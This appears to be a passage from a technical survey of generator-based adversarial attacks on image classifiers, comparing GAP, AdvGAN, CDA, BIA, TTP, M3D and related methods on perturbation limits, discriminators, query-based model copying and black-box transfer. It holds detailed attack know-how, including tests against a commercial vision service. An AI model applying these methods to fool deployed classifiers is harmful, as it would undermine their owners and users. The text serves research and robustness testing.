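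The usual comparison is with the original iterative method, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. It goes through a set of images, and whenever the current pattern fails on one, it finds a small extra change that works, adds this to the pattern and scales the total back to the limit. Poursaeed and colleagues report these fooling rates on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, with pixel values from 0 to 255:

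| Limit | Target classifier | GAP | Iterative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 10 | VGG-16 | 83.7% | 78.8% |
| L-infinity, 10 | VGG-19 | 80.1% | 77.8% |
| L-infinity, 10 | Inception | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| L2, 2,000 | VGG-16 | 93.9% | 90.3% |
| L2, 2,000 | VGG-19 | 94.9% | 84.5% |
| L2, 2,000 | ResNet-152 | 79.5% | 88.5% |

An L2 norm of 2,000, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, changes each value by only about five levels. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes. It can differ from the attack success rate, because an image that the classifier already mislabelled counts as fooled even if its new label is correct.

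GAP's lead under the L-infinity limit is modest, and the figures in the Inception row aren't directly comparable because GAP's is for Inception-v3 and the iterative method's is for Inception-v1.

On ResNet-152, GAP loses by nine points. This doesn't seem to be a weakness of generators in general, since Hayes and Danezis fooled a ResNet-152 on 91.4% of held-out images at the same L2 limit, against 90.1% for the iterative method in their test. The reason may be GAP's network. Poursaeed and colleagues used a U-Net for the L2 attacks, although a ResNet generator did better in most of their experiments. Hayes and Danezis claim to beat the iterative method consistently, but on held-out ImageNet images with the L2 limit they did worse than it on VGG-19 (86.0% against 88.6%) and slightly worse on Inception-v3. The safest reading is that a generator does about as well as the iterative method and sometimes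 a few points better.

Using the same perturbation for every image lowers the success rate. On Inception-v3 with a size limit of 10, GAP's fooling rate was 98.3% with a separate perturbation for each image. In targeted attacks on the same network, averaged over ten randomly chosen target labels, GAP produced the target label on 89.1% of images with separate perturbations and on 52.0% with a universal one.

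On VGG-16 the order is reversed, with 80.8% for separate perturbations and 83.7% for the universal one. The best universal perturbation can't beat the best per-image generator, because a per-image generator can output the same pattern whatever the image. The per-image generator must therefore have fallen short of what it could have learned. Published success rates for generators measure what one training run achieved, and another run could do better.

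### A soft penalty or a hard limit

AdvGAN's hinge loss and Baluja and Fischer's distance penalty are both soft limits, which the generator can exceed, though doing so increases its loss. When Baluja and Fischer set the penalty's weight, $\beta$, to 0.010, their three generator designs made the classifier output the target digit for 62% to 69% of MNIST images. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.001 raised this to 89% to 96%, but the outputs resembled the original digits less. A builder can therefore raise the success rate by weakening the penalty, so a rate from a soft penalty means little without a measurement of the perturbations that produced it.

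GAP enforces the limit by arithmetic. If $r$ is the generator's raw output, the perturbation is

$$\delta = r \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\epsilon}{\|r\|_p}\right)$$

The program adds $\delta$ to the image and clips the sum to the valid pixel range. The table below shows three pixel values with an L-infinity limit of 10. The largest raw value is 25, so the scaling factor is $10/25 = 0.4$.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
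|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 250 | 40 | 128 |
| Raw output | 25 | −5 | 15 |
| Scaled perturbation | 10 | −2 | 6 |
| Sum | 260 | 38 | 134 |
| After clipping to 0–255 | 255 | 38 | 134 |
| Final change | 5 | −2 | 6 |

Clipping can only bring a pixel closer to its original value, so the final change stays within the limit. The formula only shrinks outputs that exceed the limit, so a largest raw value of 8 would have given a factor of 1 and left the perturbation unchanged. With an L2 limit of 10, the raw output's norm of 29.6 would give a factor of about 0.34.

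Under an L-infinity limit, scaling can leave some of the allowed change unused, because one large raw value shrinks all the others. In the example, pixel 2 changes by 2 although it could change by 10. Clipping each raw value separately to between −10 and 10 would give 10, −5 and 10, which uses more of the allowed change. However, a clipped value passes no gradient back, so the generator can't learn from it that the pixel should move the other way. In practice, training seems to fix the problem with scaling. Poursaeed and colleagues observe that their network learned to use the maximum at each pixel under the L-infinity limit, whereas under the L2 limit on VGG-16 it put a bird-like shape in one corner.

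A hard limit also makes results easier to compare, because the builder can train at several values of $\epsilon$ and report the result at each. GAP's per-image attack on VGG-16 fooled the classifier on 66.9% of images at a limit of 7, 80.8% at 10 and 88.5% at 13. On Inception-v3, the rate was 85.3% at a limit of 7.

The limit should apply during training as well as in the final test. If an attacker trains with a soft L2 penalty and enforces an L-infinity limit only in the final test, the generator may learn to rely on large changes to a few pixels, which the limit then removes.

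Hayes and Danezis first scale each perturbation to a tenth of the size limit, then raise that fraction whenever the training loss stops falling. They also penalize the perturbation's norm, but this has an effect only if the program holds the scaling factor constant for a while. If it recalculates the factor for every output, as their formula suggests, each perturbation has the same norm whatever the network outputs, and the penalty supplies no gradient.

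AdvGAN's hinge limits the perturbation from one pass, so the total can grow if the generator is run repeatedly on its own output. Ten passes with a norm of 2 each could move an image by up to 20. *PAR-AdvGAN* describes a multi-pass attack whose generator receives both the original image and the current one. Its loss penalises the size of the latest change and the total distance from the original. Both penalties are soft, so a tester who needs a guaranteed limit still has to scale or clip the total perturbation.

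### One target label or all of them

A targeted generator can be built for one label or for any label. Baluja and Fischer trained ten networks, one for each MNIST digit. Poursaeed and colleagues attacked a classifier with 1,000 labels and tested their targeted attacks on a random sample of ten.

With one generator per label, the three million gradient computations for training in the earlier illustration become three billion for 1,000 labels. Storage is a smaller problem. Merrigan and Smeaton's face generator takes up 85.5 MB, so a thousand generators of that size would take up about 85 GB, but they also compressed theirs to 8 MB without making it less successful.

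The alternative is a class-conditional generator, which receives the target label as an extra input. *AI-GAN* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) trains one by drawing a random target label for each image. With 1,000 labels and the same three million computations, such a generator trains on each label only about 3,000 times, compared with three million times for a generator dedicated to one label. The method can work only if what the network learns about one label helps it with the others. To make this easier, Bai and colleagues first use a separate task that needs no labels to train the part of the generator that processes the image.

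Their results suggest that a good deal carries over. With changes of at most 8/255, one generator reached an average success rate of 95.4% against a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, and 87.8% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels. Success varied with the target label, ranging from 88.9% to 98.9% against a Wide ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10. Bai and colleagues didn't test more than 100 labels, so it's unclear how far the success rate would fall with 1,000. They mention another class-conditional generator, GAP++ (2020), which extends GAP in the same way.

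Bai and colleagues also report that AI-GAN beats AdvGAN in most cases, but their two CIFAR-10 figures for AdvGAN appear to be swapped. They give 99.3% for ResNet-32 and 94.7% for Wide ResNet-34, the reverse of what Xiao and colleagues report. With the figures swapped back, AI-GAN is slightly ahead on ResNet-32 and 3.5 points behind on Wide ResNet-34. It is still ahead in three of the four comparisons, including both on MNIST, and it needs only one generator for all ten labels.

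Conditioning the generator on a label doesn't always let the attacker choose any target. Yu and colleagues' generator receives the class that the image should show, and a fixed list pairs each class with one wrong label, such as 0 with 7 and 1 with 3. Changing the pairs requires retraining the generator.

### Evidence for and against the discriminator

Xiao and colleagues compared three training losses on MNIST with a limit of 0.3 per pixel. AdvGAN's full loss reached a success rate of 98.3%. Without the discriminator, the fooling loss and the hinge together reached 91.1%. Replacing the hinge with a plain L2 penalty, much as in Baluja and Fischer's attack, lowered the rate to 86.2%.

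Poursaeed and colleagues found the opposite. Adding a discriminator's loss to the fooling loss for universal perturbations made their results worse, so they left it out, though they give no figures. In *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models*, Hashemi, Bär and colleagues (2021) state the finding more broadly, as a reason to train attack generators without a discriminator. They support it by citing earlier papers, including GAP, so their statement shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

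The gain that Xiao and colleagues report is surprising. Their discriminator adds a requirement that the images look real, and an extra requirement can't raise the highest success rate a generator could reach in principle. It can only help training get closer to that rate. One plausible explanation is that a generator trained with the L2 hinge alone concentrates its change in a few pixels, and the L-infinity limit in the test then removes much of it. A discriminator can easily detect a few isolated bright pixels, so training against it would spread the change more evenly. If this is the reason, hard scaling during training should give much the same benefit without a discriminator. Xiao and colleagues don't test this, and they give only one figure per loss, so some of the difference could be due to chance or to the choice of weights.

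The two findings are also compatible because a discriminator and a size limit measure different things. A discriminator learns to separate a collection of altered images from a collection of real ones, without comparing each altered image with its original. If a dataset contained only two photographs, A and B, and a generator turned A into B and B into A, the altered collection would be identical to the real one. No discriminator could tell them apart, yet every image would have changed completely. Conversely, a faint checkerboard that changes each pixel by two levels leaves every photograph looking the same to a person, but a discriminator could easily learn to detect it.

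A universal perturbation, like the checkerboard, puts the same pattern in every altered image and in no real one, so the discriminator can very easily tell them apart. To avoid detection, the generator would have to weaken the pattern that fools the classifier. This may be why the extra loss made GAP perform worse.

The size of the limit probably matters too. GAP's limit of 10 levels is about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes most perturbations hard to see whatever their shape. Xiao and colleagues allowed 0.3 on MNIST, nearly eight times as much. Within that limit, a generator can add scattered specks or thicken a digit's strokes, and a discriminator can favour whichever looks more natural. This explanation fits both results but isn't proven, because the experiments also used different datasets, classifiers and goals.

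In a later test, Merrigan and Smeaton adapted AdvGAN++ to face recognition and trained it with and without the discriminator at the same medium size threshold. Their table gives a success rate of 0.98 for both versions against the recogniser used in training, although their text gives 0.96 for the version with the discriminator. Removing the discriminator cut training time from 20 to 15 minutes per epoch and made training more stable. With looser thresholds, however, the results without a discriminator deteriorated quickly, as expected if a discriminator is useful mainly when the limit is loose.

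They also found that the trained discriminator gave every image a probability of about 0.5, whether altered or not. They concluded that it had not learned to detect altered images and so could not have trained the generator to hide the changes. But as in any GAN, perfectly hidden changes would give the same result. To tell which happened, a tester can freeze the finished generator and train a new discriminator on its outputs. If the new discriminator easily distinguishes altered images from unaltered ones, the old one was too weak.

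Merrigan and Smeaton did get one result that favours keeping the discriminator. After they blurred the images, the attack trained with it still succeeded at a rate of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the attack trained without it. The discriminator may have pushed the generator towards smoother changes that survive blurring. The difference could also be due to the learning rate, since they say that removing the discriminator let them use a learning rate ten times as high.

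Hard scaling without a discriminator is the sensible starting point for a per-image attack with a small budget. This shortens training and leaves several fewer settings to tune. A discriminator is worth trying if the budget is large enough for the changes to be visible, or if the images must still work after processing such as blurring.

The discriminator shouldn't be relied on to keep perturbations small. In *GE-AdvGAN*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained AdvGAN with its discriminator and a size limit of 16 levels. They measured an average change of 15.0 to 15.3 levels per value, so nearly every value in the image had changed by nearly the maximum allowed.

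The same experiments suggest that other parts of the training matter more. Zhu and colleagues left the discriminator as it was, arguing that it doesn't assess how well a perturbation fools the target. They changed the gradient that the generator receives from the fooling loss, and success against Inception-v3, the network used in training, rose from 54.7% to 95.9%. Xiao and colleagues gained only seven points from the discriminator. AdvGAN's performance also depends heavily on who trains it. Xiao and colleagues' version had fooled the same classifier on every test photograph, even though their attack was targeted, which is harder, and had a much smaller limit on the perturbation's size. Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of four settings on their method but did not try it without the discriminator, and Mangla and colleagues did not try AdvGAN++ without one either.

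### Attacks that still train a discriminator

In some designs the discriminator does more than judge realism. AI-GAN's has two outputs. One separates real images from altered ones, and the other is trained to give altered images their correct labels. To make the second output harder to fool, Bai and colleagues also train it on adversarial examples from a per-image attack. A later paper on AI-GAN, *Towards Efficiently Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in IoT Systems* (2021), says this attack is PGD, chosen for its strength. The generator has to make both the target classifier and this second output give the chosen wrong label. The discriminator thus serves partly as an extra, more resistant target, which could strengthen the attack even if it did nothing for realism. Bai and colleagues report no run without the discriminator, so its contribution is unknown.

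A discriminator is most needed when there is no original image to stay close to. In *Customizing an Adversarial Example Generator with Class-Conditional GANs*, Tsai (2018) trains a generator that takes random numbers, the class the image should show and the wrong label the target should give. Without an original to measure distance from, no norm limits the result, so only the GAN's own loss keeps the image realistic and in the right class. The fooling loss can outweigh it. When Tsai applied the fooling loss to every image, 1s and 7s meant to be classified as "2" developed spots at both ends and started to look like 2s. Tsai prevented this by switching off the fooling loss for images that already fooled the target.

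Recent attacks that alter existing inputs differ on whether to use a discriminator. GE-AdvGAN keeps AdvGAN's discriminator, and PAR-AdvGAN trains one with a squared loss. The 2026 attack on human skeleton data described earlier has none in its attack stage, and neither does Tricker, another generator attack from 2026. The discriminator seems to remain mainly in direct extensions of AdvGAN, whose designers inherited it and concentrated on improving other parts.

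## Attacking a classifier whose weights are hidden

An attacker who can't see the target's weights needs another classifier to supply the gradients for training the generator. If the target accepts queries, the attacker can train a copy of it on its outputs. If it doesn't, or if making many queries would cost too much or attract attention, the attacker trains the generator against a surrogate, usually a public model, and relies on the adversarial examples transferring to the target. A generator trained against a public model is also easier to reuse on other targets than one trained against a copy of a particular target.

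### Copying the target through queries

Xiao and colleagues tested two versions of the copying attack with AdvGAN. In static distillation, the attacker sends the target a set of ordinary images, records its outputs and trains a copy to reproduce them:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathcal{H}(f(x), b(x))\right]$$

Here $b$ is the hidden target, $f$ is the copy, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the cross-entropy between their outputs, which is smallest when the copy gives each label the same probability as the target does. The attacker then freezes $f$ and trains the generator against it, as in a semi-white-box attack. If the target returns only a label, the attacker can assign that label a probability of 1, but a label carries less information than a full set of probabilities.

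Static distillation worked badly on most targets. On MNIST model A, the success rate was 30.7%, less than a third of the semi-white-box rate. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, it was 10.3%. That network already mislabels 7.6% of ordinary test images, so if the success rate counts any wrong label, the attack raised the error rate by only about 2.7 percentage points.

A copy trained only on ordinary images learns to agree with the target only on ordinary images. The generator is trained to produce inputs that the copy mislabels, and these lie outside the copy's training data, where the two models may behave differently. Suppose that two pixels always match in ordinary images. Both are 0.6 in images of class P and 0.4 in images of class Q, though people tell the classes apart by the rest of the picture. The target answers P when the first pixel is above 0.5, while the copy has learned to use the second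 pixel instead. They agree on every ordinary image, so the distillation loss doesn't reveal the difference. With a budget of 0.25, the generator learns to lower the second pixel of a P image to 0.35, which changes the copy's answer to Q but leaves the target's at P.

Querying the target on the altered image exposes the mistake. The target classifies an image with pixel values of 0.6 and 0.35 as P, and one with values of 0.4 and 0.4 as Q. No threshold on the second pixel alone fits both labels, so the retrained copy has to give the first pixel some weight. The generator can then reduce its loss by lowering the first pixel as well, and lowering it by 0.25 changes the target's label too.

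Dynamic distillation repeats this correction throughout training. Round $i$ has two steps:

1. Starting from the previous round's weights, train the generator and the discriminator with AdvGAN's full loss against the current copy, $f_{i-1}$.
2. Query the target on the generator's new outputs and update the copy on both kinds of image:

$$f_i = \arg\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathcal{H}(f(x), b(x)) + \mathcal{H}(f(x + G_i(x)), b(x + G_i(x)))\right]$$

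The first term keeps the copy accurate on ordinary images, and the second corrects it on the images that the generator currently produces. Xiao and colleagues report these success rates:

| Target | Semi-white-box | Static copy | Dynamic copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST model A | 97.9% | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| MNIST model B | 97.1% | 66.6% | 90.1% |
| MNIST model C | 98.3% | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-32 | 94.7% | 10.3% | 78.5% |
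| CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet-34 | 99.3% | 13.3% | 81.8% |

Static distillation did much better on model C than on the other targets, probably because the copy had the same architecture as model C. Two networks with the same architecture seem to make similar mistakes even on inputs that neither was trained on. An attacker who can guess the target's architecture may therefore rely less on queries to correct the copy.

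The black-box attack by Xiao and colleagues partly depends on transfer, although they say it doesn't. The generator's gradients come from the copy, but its outputs have to fool the target classifier. Dynamic distillation makes this more likely by training the copy to agree with the target on the inputs that the attack uses.

The paper does not report how many queries the attack makes. If an attacker used 10,000 images and 50 rounds, with one query per altered image in each round, the attack would take 510,000 queries, including the first pass over the ordinary images. Static distillation would need only 10,000. A tester who repeats the experiment should report the success rate at several query totals, since the owner of a real service might block the attacker long before the last round.

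The attacker also needs suitable images to train the copy. Xiao and colleagues kept these images separate from other training data, but they describe that other data as the target's in one passage and AdvGAN's in another. Either way, the images apparently came from the same dataset, so an attacker with less similar images might do worse.

### Transfer with a relativistic loss

Without queries, the attacker can't correct the surrogate, so the generator has to learn from the start to make changes that work on other models. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019) changed the fooling loss for this purpose in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*. Later papers call their method CDA (cross-domain attack). Its generator outputs a whole image, which the attack clips to within $\epsilon$ of the original. Naseer and colleagues call the frozen surrogate a discriminator, but it is an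 ordinary classifier and doesn't distinguish real images from generated ones.

The simplest untargeted attack trains the generator to raise the cross-entropy for the correct label $y$. CDA raises a relativistic cross-entropy instead, which depends on how much the logits have changed:

$$\max_\theta \; \text{CE}\left(a(x') - a(x),\; y\right)$$

Here $a(x)$ is the surrogate's list of logits for the original image, $a(x')$ is its list for the altered image, and $\theta$ stands for the generator's weights. CE applies softmax to the differences before computing the cross-entropy.

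The difference is proportionally greatest at the start of training. Suppose a surrogate with three labels gives an original image logits of 8, 2 and 1, the first for the correct label. Its probability for that label is 0.997. The gradient of ordinary cross-entropy with respect to the correct logit is the probability minus one, or about −0.003, so an image that the surrogate labels confidently has almost no influence on the generator. If the generator hasn't changed the image yet, the relativistic loss applies softmax to three zeros, which gives each label a probability of one third and a gradient of −0.67 for the correct logit. If the altered image's logits later become 5, 4 and 1, the gradient is −0.28 for cross-entropy and −0.99 for the relativistic loss.

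Naseer and colleagues trained on paintings with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. Replacing plain cross-entropy with the relativistic loss raised the fooling rate on four other networks by 7 to 9 points, for example from 79.2% to 87.0% on VGG-16. They suggest that the loss's comparison with the original image produces a signal that doesn't depend on the type of training image. A simpler explanation is that the relativistic loss lets confidently labelled images contribute to training from the beginning. The logarithm in GAP's loss has a similar effect at the start, so the comparison with plain cross-entropy probably overstates what is new about the relativistic loss.

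### Training on the wrong kind of image

The term "cross-domain" covers two situations, one much harder than the other. In the easier one, the attacker lacks the target's training images but has a surrogate trained on them. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate and pixel changes limited to 10 levels out of 255, generators trained on paintings, comics and ImageNet photographs fooled VGG-16 on 87.0%, 88.9% and 95.4% of ImageNet images, respectively. Attackers therefore lose fairly little by training the generator on unrelated pictures if the surrogate was trained on ImageNet.

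In the harder situation, the surrogate also comes from another field. Naseer and colleagues used ChexNet, which detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, and attacked ImageNet classifiers. These were the fooling rates on ResNet-50:

| Source of the change | Limit of 10 | Limit of 16 | Limit of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 18.1% | 25.8% | 47.2% |
| Generator trained on chest X-rays | 22.0% | 34.5% | 62.2% |
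| Generator trained on comics | 33.7% | 51.8% | 71.9% |

The paper's conclusion cites success rates of about 88% and 72%, but these are for a limit of 32 levels, where noise alone changes many labels. At 10 levels, the generator trained on X-rays had a success rate only four percentage points higher than noise. This is evidence that some perturbations carry over between unrelated tasks, but it doesn't show that an attacker can do without a relevant surrogate.

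Transfer also varied with the pair of networks. A generator trained on ImageNet with VGG-16 as the surrogate fooled the closely related VGG-19 on 99.4% of images but ResNet-152 on only 52.6%. The older iterative universal perturbation, computed on the same surrogate, fooled ResNet-152 on 63.4%. Transfer from ResNet-152 to VGG-16 was much better than the reverse.

### Pushing intermediate features apart

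Later methods train the generator to change what happens inside the surrogate instead of its final scores. Nakka and Salzmann (2021), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, studied transfer to different architectures, data and tasks. They identified mid-level features, the numbers that a network computes in its intermediate layers, as the common ground between them. Their attack, LTP, trains the generator to maximise the distance between the features of the original and altered images. *NAT* (2025) writes this loss as

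$$\max_\theta \; \|f_l(x) - f_l(x')\|_2^2$$

where $f_l(x)$ is the output of layer $l$ of the surrogate. The formula contains no labels, so the attacker doesn't need labelled images. It also doesn't specify a wrong answer, only that the features should end up far from where they started.

A year later, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, replaced distance with direction. Their method, BIA, minimises the cosine similarity between the two sets of features:

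$$\min_\theta \; \cos\left(f_l(x'), f_l(x)\right)$$

Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the features' overall strength. If the features change from (3, 4) to (6, 8), the squared distance in LTP's loss is 25, but the cosine similarity stays at 1 because the ratio between the features is the same. To lower the cosine similarity, the generator has to change how strong the features are relative to each other.

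Zhang and colleagues reversed Naseer and colleagues' harder test by assuming that the attacker has only ImageNet images and classifiers, while the target classifies other data, such as digits, birds, cars or aircraft. They trained each generator for one pass over about 1.2 million ImageNet images and applied it directly to seven other datasets, changing each pixel by at most 10 levels.

They also tested two additions. Random normalisation changes the brightness and contrast of both images before they enter the surrogate, so that training covers more kinds of data. At its average setting, it cuts contrast to about 30%. Real datasets do differ in contrast: the spread of pixel values in ImageNet is about twice that in SVHN, one of the digit datasets. The other addition averages all the feature maps in a layer and uses the result to weight some positions more than others. Single feature maps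 may respond mostly to the background, and averaging reduces their influence.

Zhang and colleagues measured how accurate the target remained under attack. Compared with earlier attacks, their best versions lowered its accuracy by an average of 7.71 more points on datasets with broad categories and 25.91 more points on those with fine distinctions, such as between bird species. The generator was trained without the target's labels or training images, so the result is strong evidence that disturbing shared features can work beyond one dataset.

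### Why feature changes carry over

An attack on final scores only has to find the easiest way to change one model's classification. Suppose the surrogate and the target both recognise cats from fur, ears and eyes but weight these features differently. The surrogate's score is 5 × fur + ears + eyes, and the target's is fur + 4 × ears + 3 × eyes. Each model classifies an image as a cat when its score is above 4, and all three features have a value of 1 in an ordinary cat photograph.

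| | Surrogate's score | Target's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 7 | 8 |
| Fur feature reduced to 0 | 2 | 7 |
| All features reduced to 0.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

Removing the fur texture fools the surrogate but barely affects the target, whereas weakening the fur, ears and eyes together fools both. A loss on the final scores mainly pushes the generator to disturb the fur, because the surrogate relies on it most. A feature loss doesn't depend on how much the surrogate relies on each feature, so it pushes the generator more strongly to disturb the ears and eyes as well. Zhang and colleagues similarly warn that a loss on the last layer can overfit the generator to the surrogate's dataset.

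The explanation assumes that different networks compute similar features, and evidence for this is mixed. Hashemi and colleagues compared the average feature maps of VGG-16 with those of other classifiers, using a similarity index that is 1 for identical images. For ResNet-152, the similarity was 0.57 at the first layer but only 0.07 at the third and 0.01 at the sixth. For VGG-19, it was still 0.60 at the sixth. But the index compares averaged maps position by position at the same layer number, so two networks could detect the same textures and still score badly. The sixth layer, for example, is relatively much nearer the start of a 152-layer network than of a 16-layer one.

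Based on these measurements, Hashemi and colleagues focused on the first layer. They trained a universal-perturbation generator with a cross-entropy loss and a loss that rewards strong activations in that layer. On the networks used for training, the first-layer loss alone gave an average fooling rate of 7.0%, cross-entropy alone gave 84.7%, and a mixture with 70% of the weight on cross-entropy gave 91.3%. The first layer may be the most widely shared, but strongly activating it did little on its own to change the labels, so a useful layer must also influence the final decision.

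*NAT* found that LTP's feature loss still made the generator disturb only a few neurons, which responded to closely related concepts, and leave most others largely alone. The squared distance encourages this because increasing one neuron's change from 10 to 11 adds 21 to the loss, while changing an untouched neuron by 1 adds only 1. In the cat example, the generator might again concentrate on the fur. *NAT* therefore trains generators to disrupt individual neurons in a chosen layer, which lets the attacker control which concepts the perturbation affects.

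### Self-supervised transformers as surrogates

The surrogates in these attacks were mostly convolutional networks that had learned from labelled photographs. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used vision transformers trained without labels. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and repeatedly combines information from them. The paper's attack, dSVA, uses DINO, which learned to give similar representations to different views of the same image, and MAE, which learned to fill in hidden patches. Wu and colleagues expected DINO to supply information about overall shape and MAE about texture.

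Each transformer layer computes a query, a key and a value for every patch. The model compares queries with keys to decide how much of each patch's value to use. Wu and colleagues attack DINO's keys and MAE's queries, because these transferred better than the layer's complete output. Their loss for each model is

$$L = \cos\left(F(x) \odot \gamma S,\; F(x') \odot \gamma S\right)$$

where $F$ gives the chosen features, $S$ is a map of the patches that the model attends to most in the original image, and $\odot$ multiplies the features by the map patch by patch. The generator minimises an equal mixture of the DINO and MAE losses. Wu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 100, but a constant factor cancels out of cosine similarity, so this setting should make no difference if the loss is exactly as printed.

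They tested 12 targets with a limit of 10 levels. The average fooling rate was 65.1% with DINO alone, 66.4% with MAE alone and 79.5% with both, so the two models seem to complement each other. Transfer tended to improve when the attack used deeper layers, but fell at the last one, so the best features for these transformers came from near the end of the network rather than the middle.

The same experiments weaken the case for feature losses in general. Wu and colleagues also trained CDA, which uses final scores, and BIA, which uses features, with four surrogates. All four had learned from labels. Averaging their results over the 12 targets gives:

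| Surrogate | CDA | BIA |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 45.4% | 52.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 50.5% | 53.2% |
| DenseNet-169 | 64.3% | 54.8% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 75.6% | 26.1% |

The feature loss did better with two surrogates and worse with the other two. With the transformer, it did worse than CDA on every target. BIA's layers were chosen for convolutional networks, so the layer used in the transformer may have been a poor choice, but an attacker using a new surrogate would face the same difficulty. Feature losses can improve transfer, but the choice of layer and surrogate matters at least as much as using a feature loss.

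CDA with an ordinary transformer also came within four points of dSVA, and beat both single-model versions of dSVA by about ten points. Much of dSVA's lead over older results could therefore come from using transformers and two surrogates, rather than from self-supervised features. In a more direct comparison, Wu and colleagues changed only the surrogate's training, and each self-supervised model beat the supervised one on every target. However, they chose the layer, the type of feature and the balance between DINO and MAE partly by measuring transfer to target models, which an attacker who can't send queries can't do.

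### Targeted transfer

Naseer and colleagues also gave CDA a targeted loss with two terms, one for classifying the altered image as the target label and one for classifying the original image correctly. The second term depends only on the original image and the frozen surrogate, so it is constant with respect to the generator, which is effectively trained on the first term alone, a plain cross-entropy loss.

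*On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) introduced TTP, which uses real images of the target class during training. The generator learns to alter images so that the surrogate's representations of them follow the same distribution as those of the real images. This requires more than a high score for one label. For example, if real owl photographs also produce moderate scores for hawks and low scores for cars, the altered images should too. TTP also smooths the generator's output before clipping it, which discourages fine-grained noise.

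Zhao, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*, trained against surrogates that keep changing. Their method, M3D, starts from an inequality:

$$\text{error on target} \;\le\; \text{error on surrogate} \;+\; \max_{h, h'} \text{disagreement}(h, h') \;+\; \Omega$$

Here "error" means failure to produce the attacker's chosen label, and $h$ and $h'$ are any two classifiers that do well on ordinary images. The researchers treat $\Omega$ as minor. If the altered images fool the surrogate and all such classifiers agree about them, the images must also fool the target.

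No one can check every good classifier, so M3D trains two surrogates, $f_1$ and $f_2$, to disagree as much as possible. It uses three losses:

- $L_a$ is the cross-entropy of both surrogates for the target label on altered images.
- $L_d$ is the sum of the absolute differences between their output probabilities on those images.
- $L_c$ is their cross-entropy for the correct labels on ordinary images.

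The generator minimises $L_a + L_d$, and the surrogates minimise $L_c - L_d$. They are updated in turn, as in a GAN, although neither surrogate is used to assess whether an image looks real. Suppose there are only two labels, and the surrogates give the target label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 for an altered image. Then $L_d$ is $0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0$. The surrogates' next update is meant to widen this gap while keeping them accurate on ordinary images. The generator's update is meant to alter the image so that both surrogates give the target label a high probability.

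The inequality motivates this training but doesn't guarantee success. Two networks with the same architecture can disagree in only some of the ways that good classifiers can, so their measured disagreement may be much smaller than the maximum in the formula. The two-pixel example shows how far accurate models can differ on altered images.

Zhao and colleagues report how often four unseen networks gave the target label, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a limit of 16 levels. They took the figures for GAP, CDA and TTP from the TTP paper.

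| Training method | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-152 | Wide ResNet-50-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 58.5% | 71.7% | 64.9% | 61.8% |
| CDA | 64.6% | 73.6% | 70.3% | 69.3% |
| TTP | 78.2% | 81.6% | 80.6% | 78.3% |
| One fixed surrogate | 71.3% | 81.7% | 78.4% | 78.9% |
| Two trainable surrogates, no disagreement loss | 76.9% | 85.1% | 79.5% | 80.2% |
| M3D | 92.4% | 94.4% | 93.9% | 93.9% |

Adding a second surrogate raised the success rate by 1 to 6 percentage points, and training the two to disagree raised it by another 9 to 16. Since Zhao and colleagues ran all three versions themselves, this is good evidence that the disagreement matters. The gain over TTP was even larger when the surrogate was less similar to the target. For attacks transferred from VGG-19 to ResNet-152, the success rate was 68.4%, compared with 27.2% for TTP.

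The evidence for TTP's own objective is weaker. Zhao and colleagues' version with one fixed surrogate uses plain cross-entropy, yet it almost matches TTP. It beats CDA by 7 to 10 points even though CDA's targeted loss also amounts to plain cross-entropy, so something other than the loss must explain that gap. One candidate is the smoothing step, which M3D takes from TTP.

Zhao and colleagues also tested both attacks on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service, using 100 adversarial examples for each of five target labels. M3D succeeded on 23% to 61% of them and TTP on 0% to 26%. They counted an attack as successful if the service's ten most likely answers included the target label or one they considered similar, such as "dog" for bulldog or "signage" for street sign. They didn't report how often these answers appeared for unaltered images. The results support M3D's advantage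 over TTP, but they are weaker evidence of how often either attack would control the service's top answer.

### Choosing surrogates for a test

The success of a transfer attack depends so much on the surrogate that a test with only one can be misleading. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose that an organisation test its own model with more than two surrogates, including at least one similar to the target and one dissimilar. They measure similarity with centred kernel alignment, a score from 0 to 1 of how similarly two networks respond internally to the same inputs. Most pairs of convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57, so Cox and Bunzel suggest treating scores above about 0.55 as high and below about 0.35 as low. Computing the score requires the target's internal activations, which an outside attacker does not have.

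Cox and Bunzel expect surrogates similar to the target to transfer better but report no experiments. The high transfer between VGG-16 and VGG-19 fits their expectation. Wu and colleagues' results show that transfer also depends on which model is the surrogate and which is the target. With CDA, the transformer surrogate fooled the convolutional DenseNet-121 on 90.1% of images, more than either VGG-19 or ResNet-152 did. Against Swin-B, another transformer, the three convolutional surrogates succeeded on only 12% to 27% of images, while the transformer surrogate succeeded on 62.1%. An owner who tested Swin-B only with convolutional surrogates would badly underestimate the risk.

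## Searching a generator's input space for new images that fool a classifier

Every generator described so far was trained to attack. An attacker can also use a GAN trained only on ordinary data, freeze it, and search for a latent vector that produces an image people label correctly but the target classifier mislabels.

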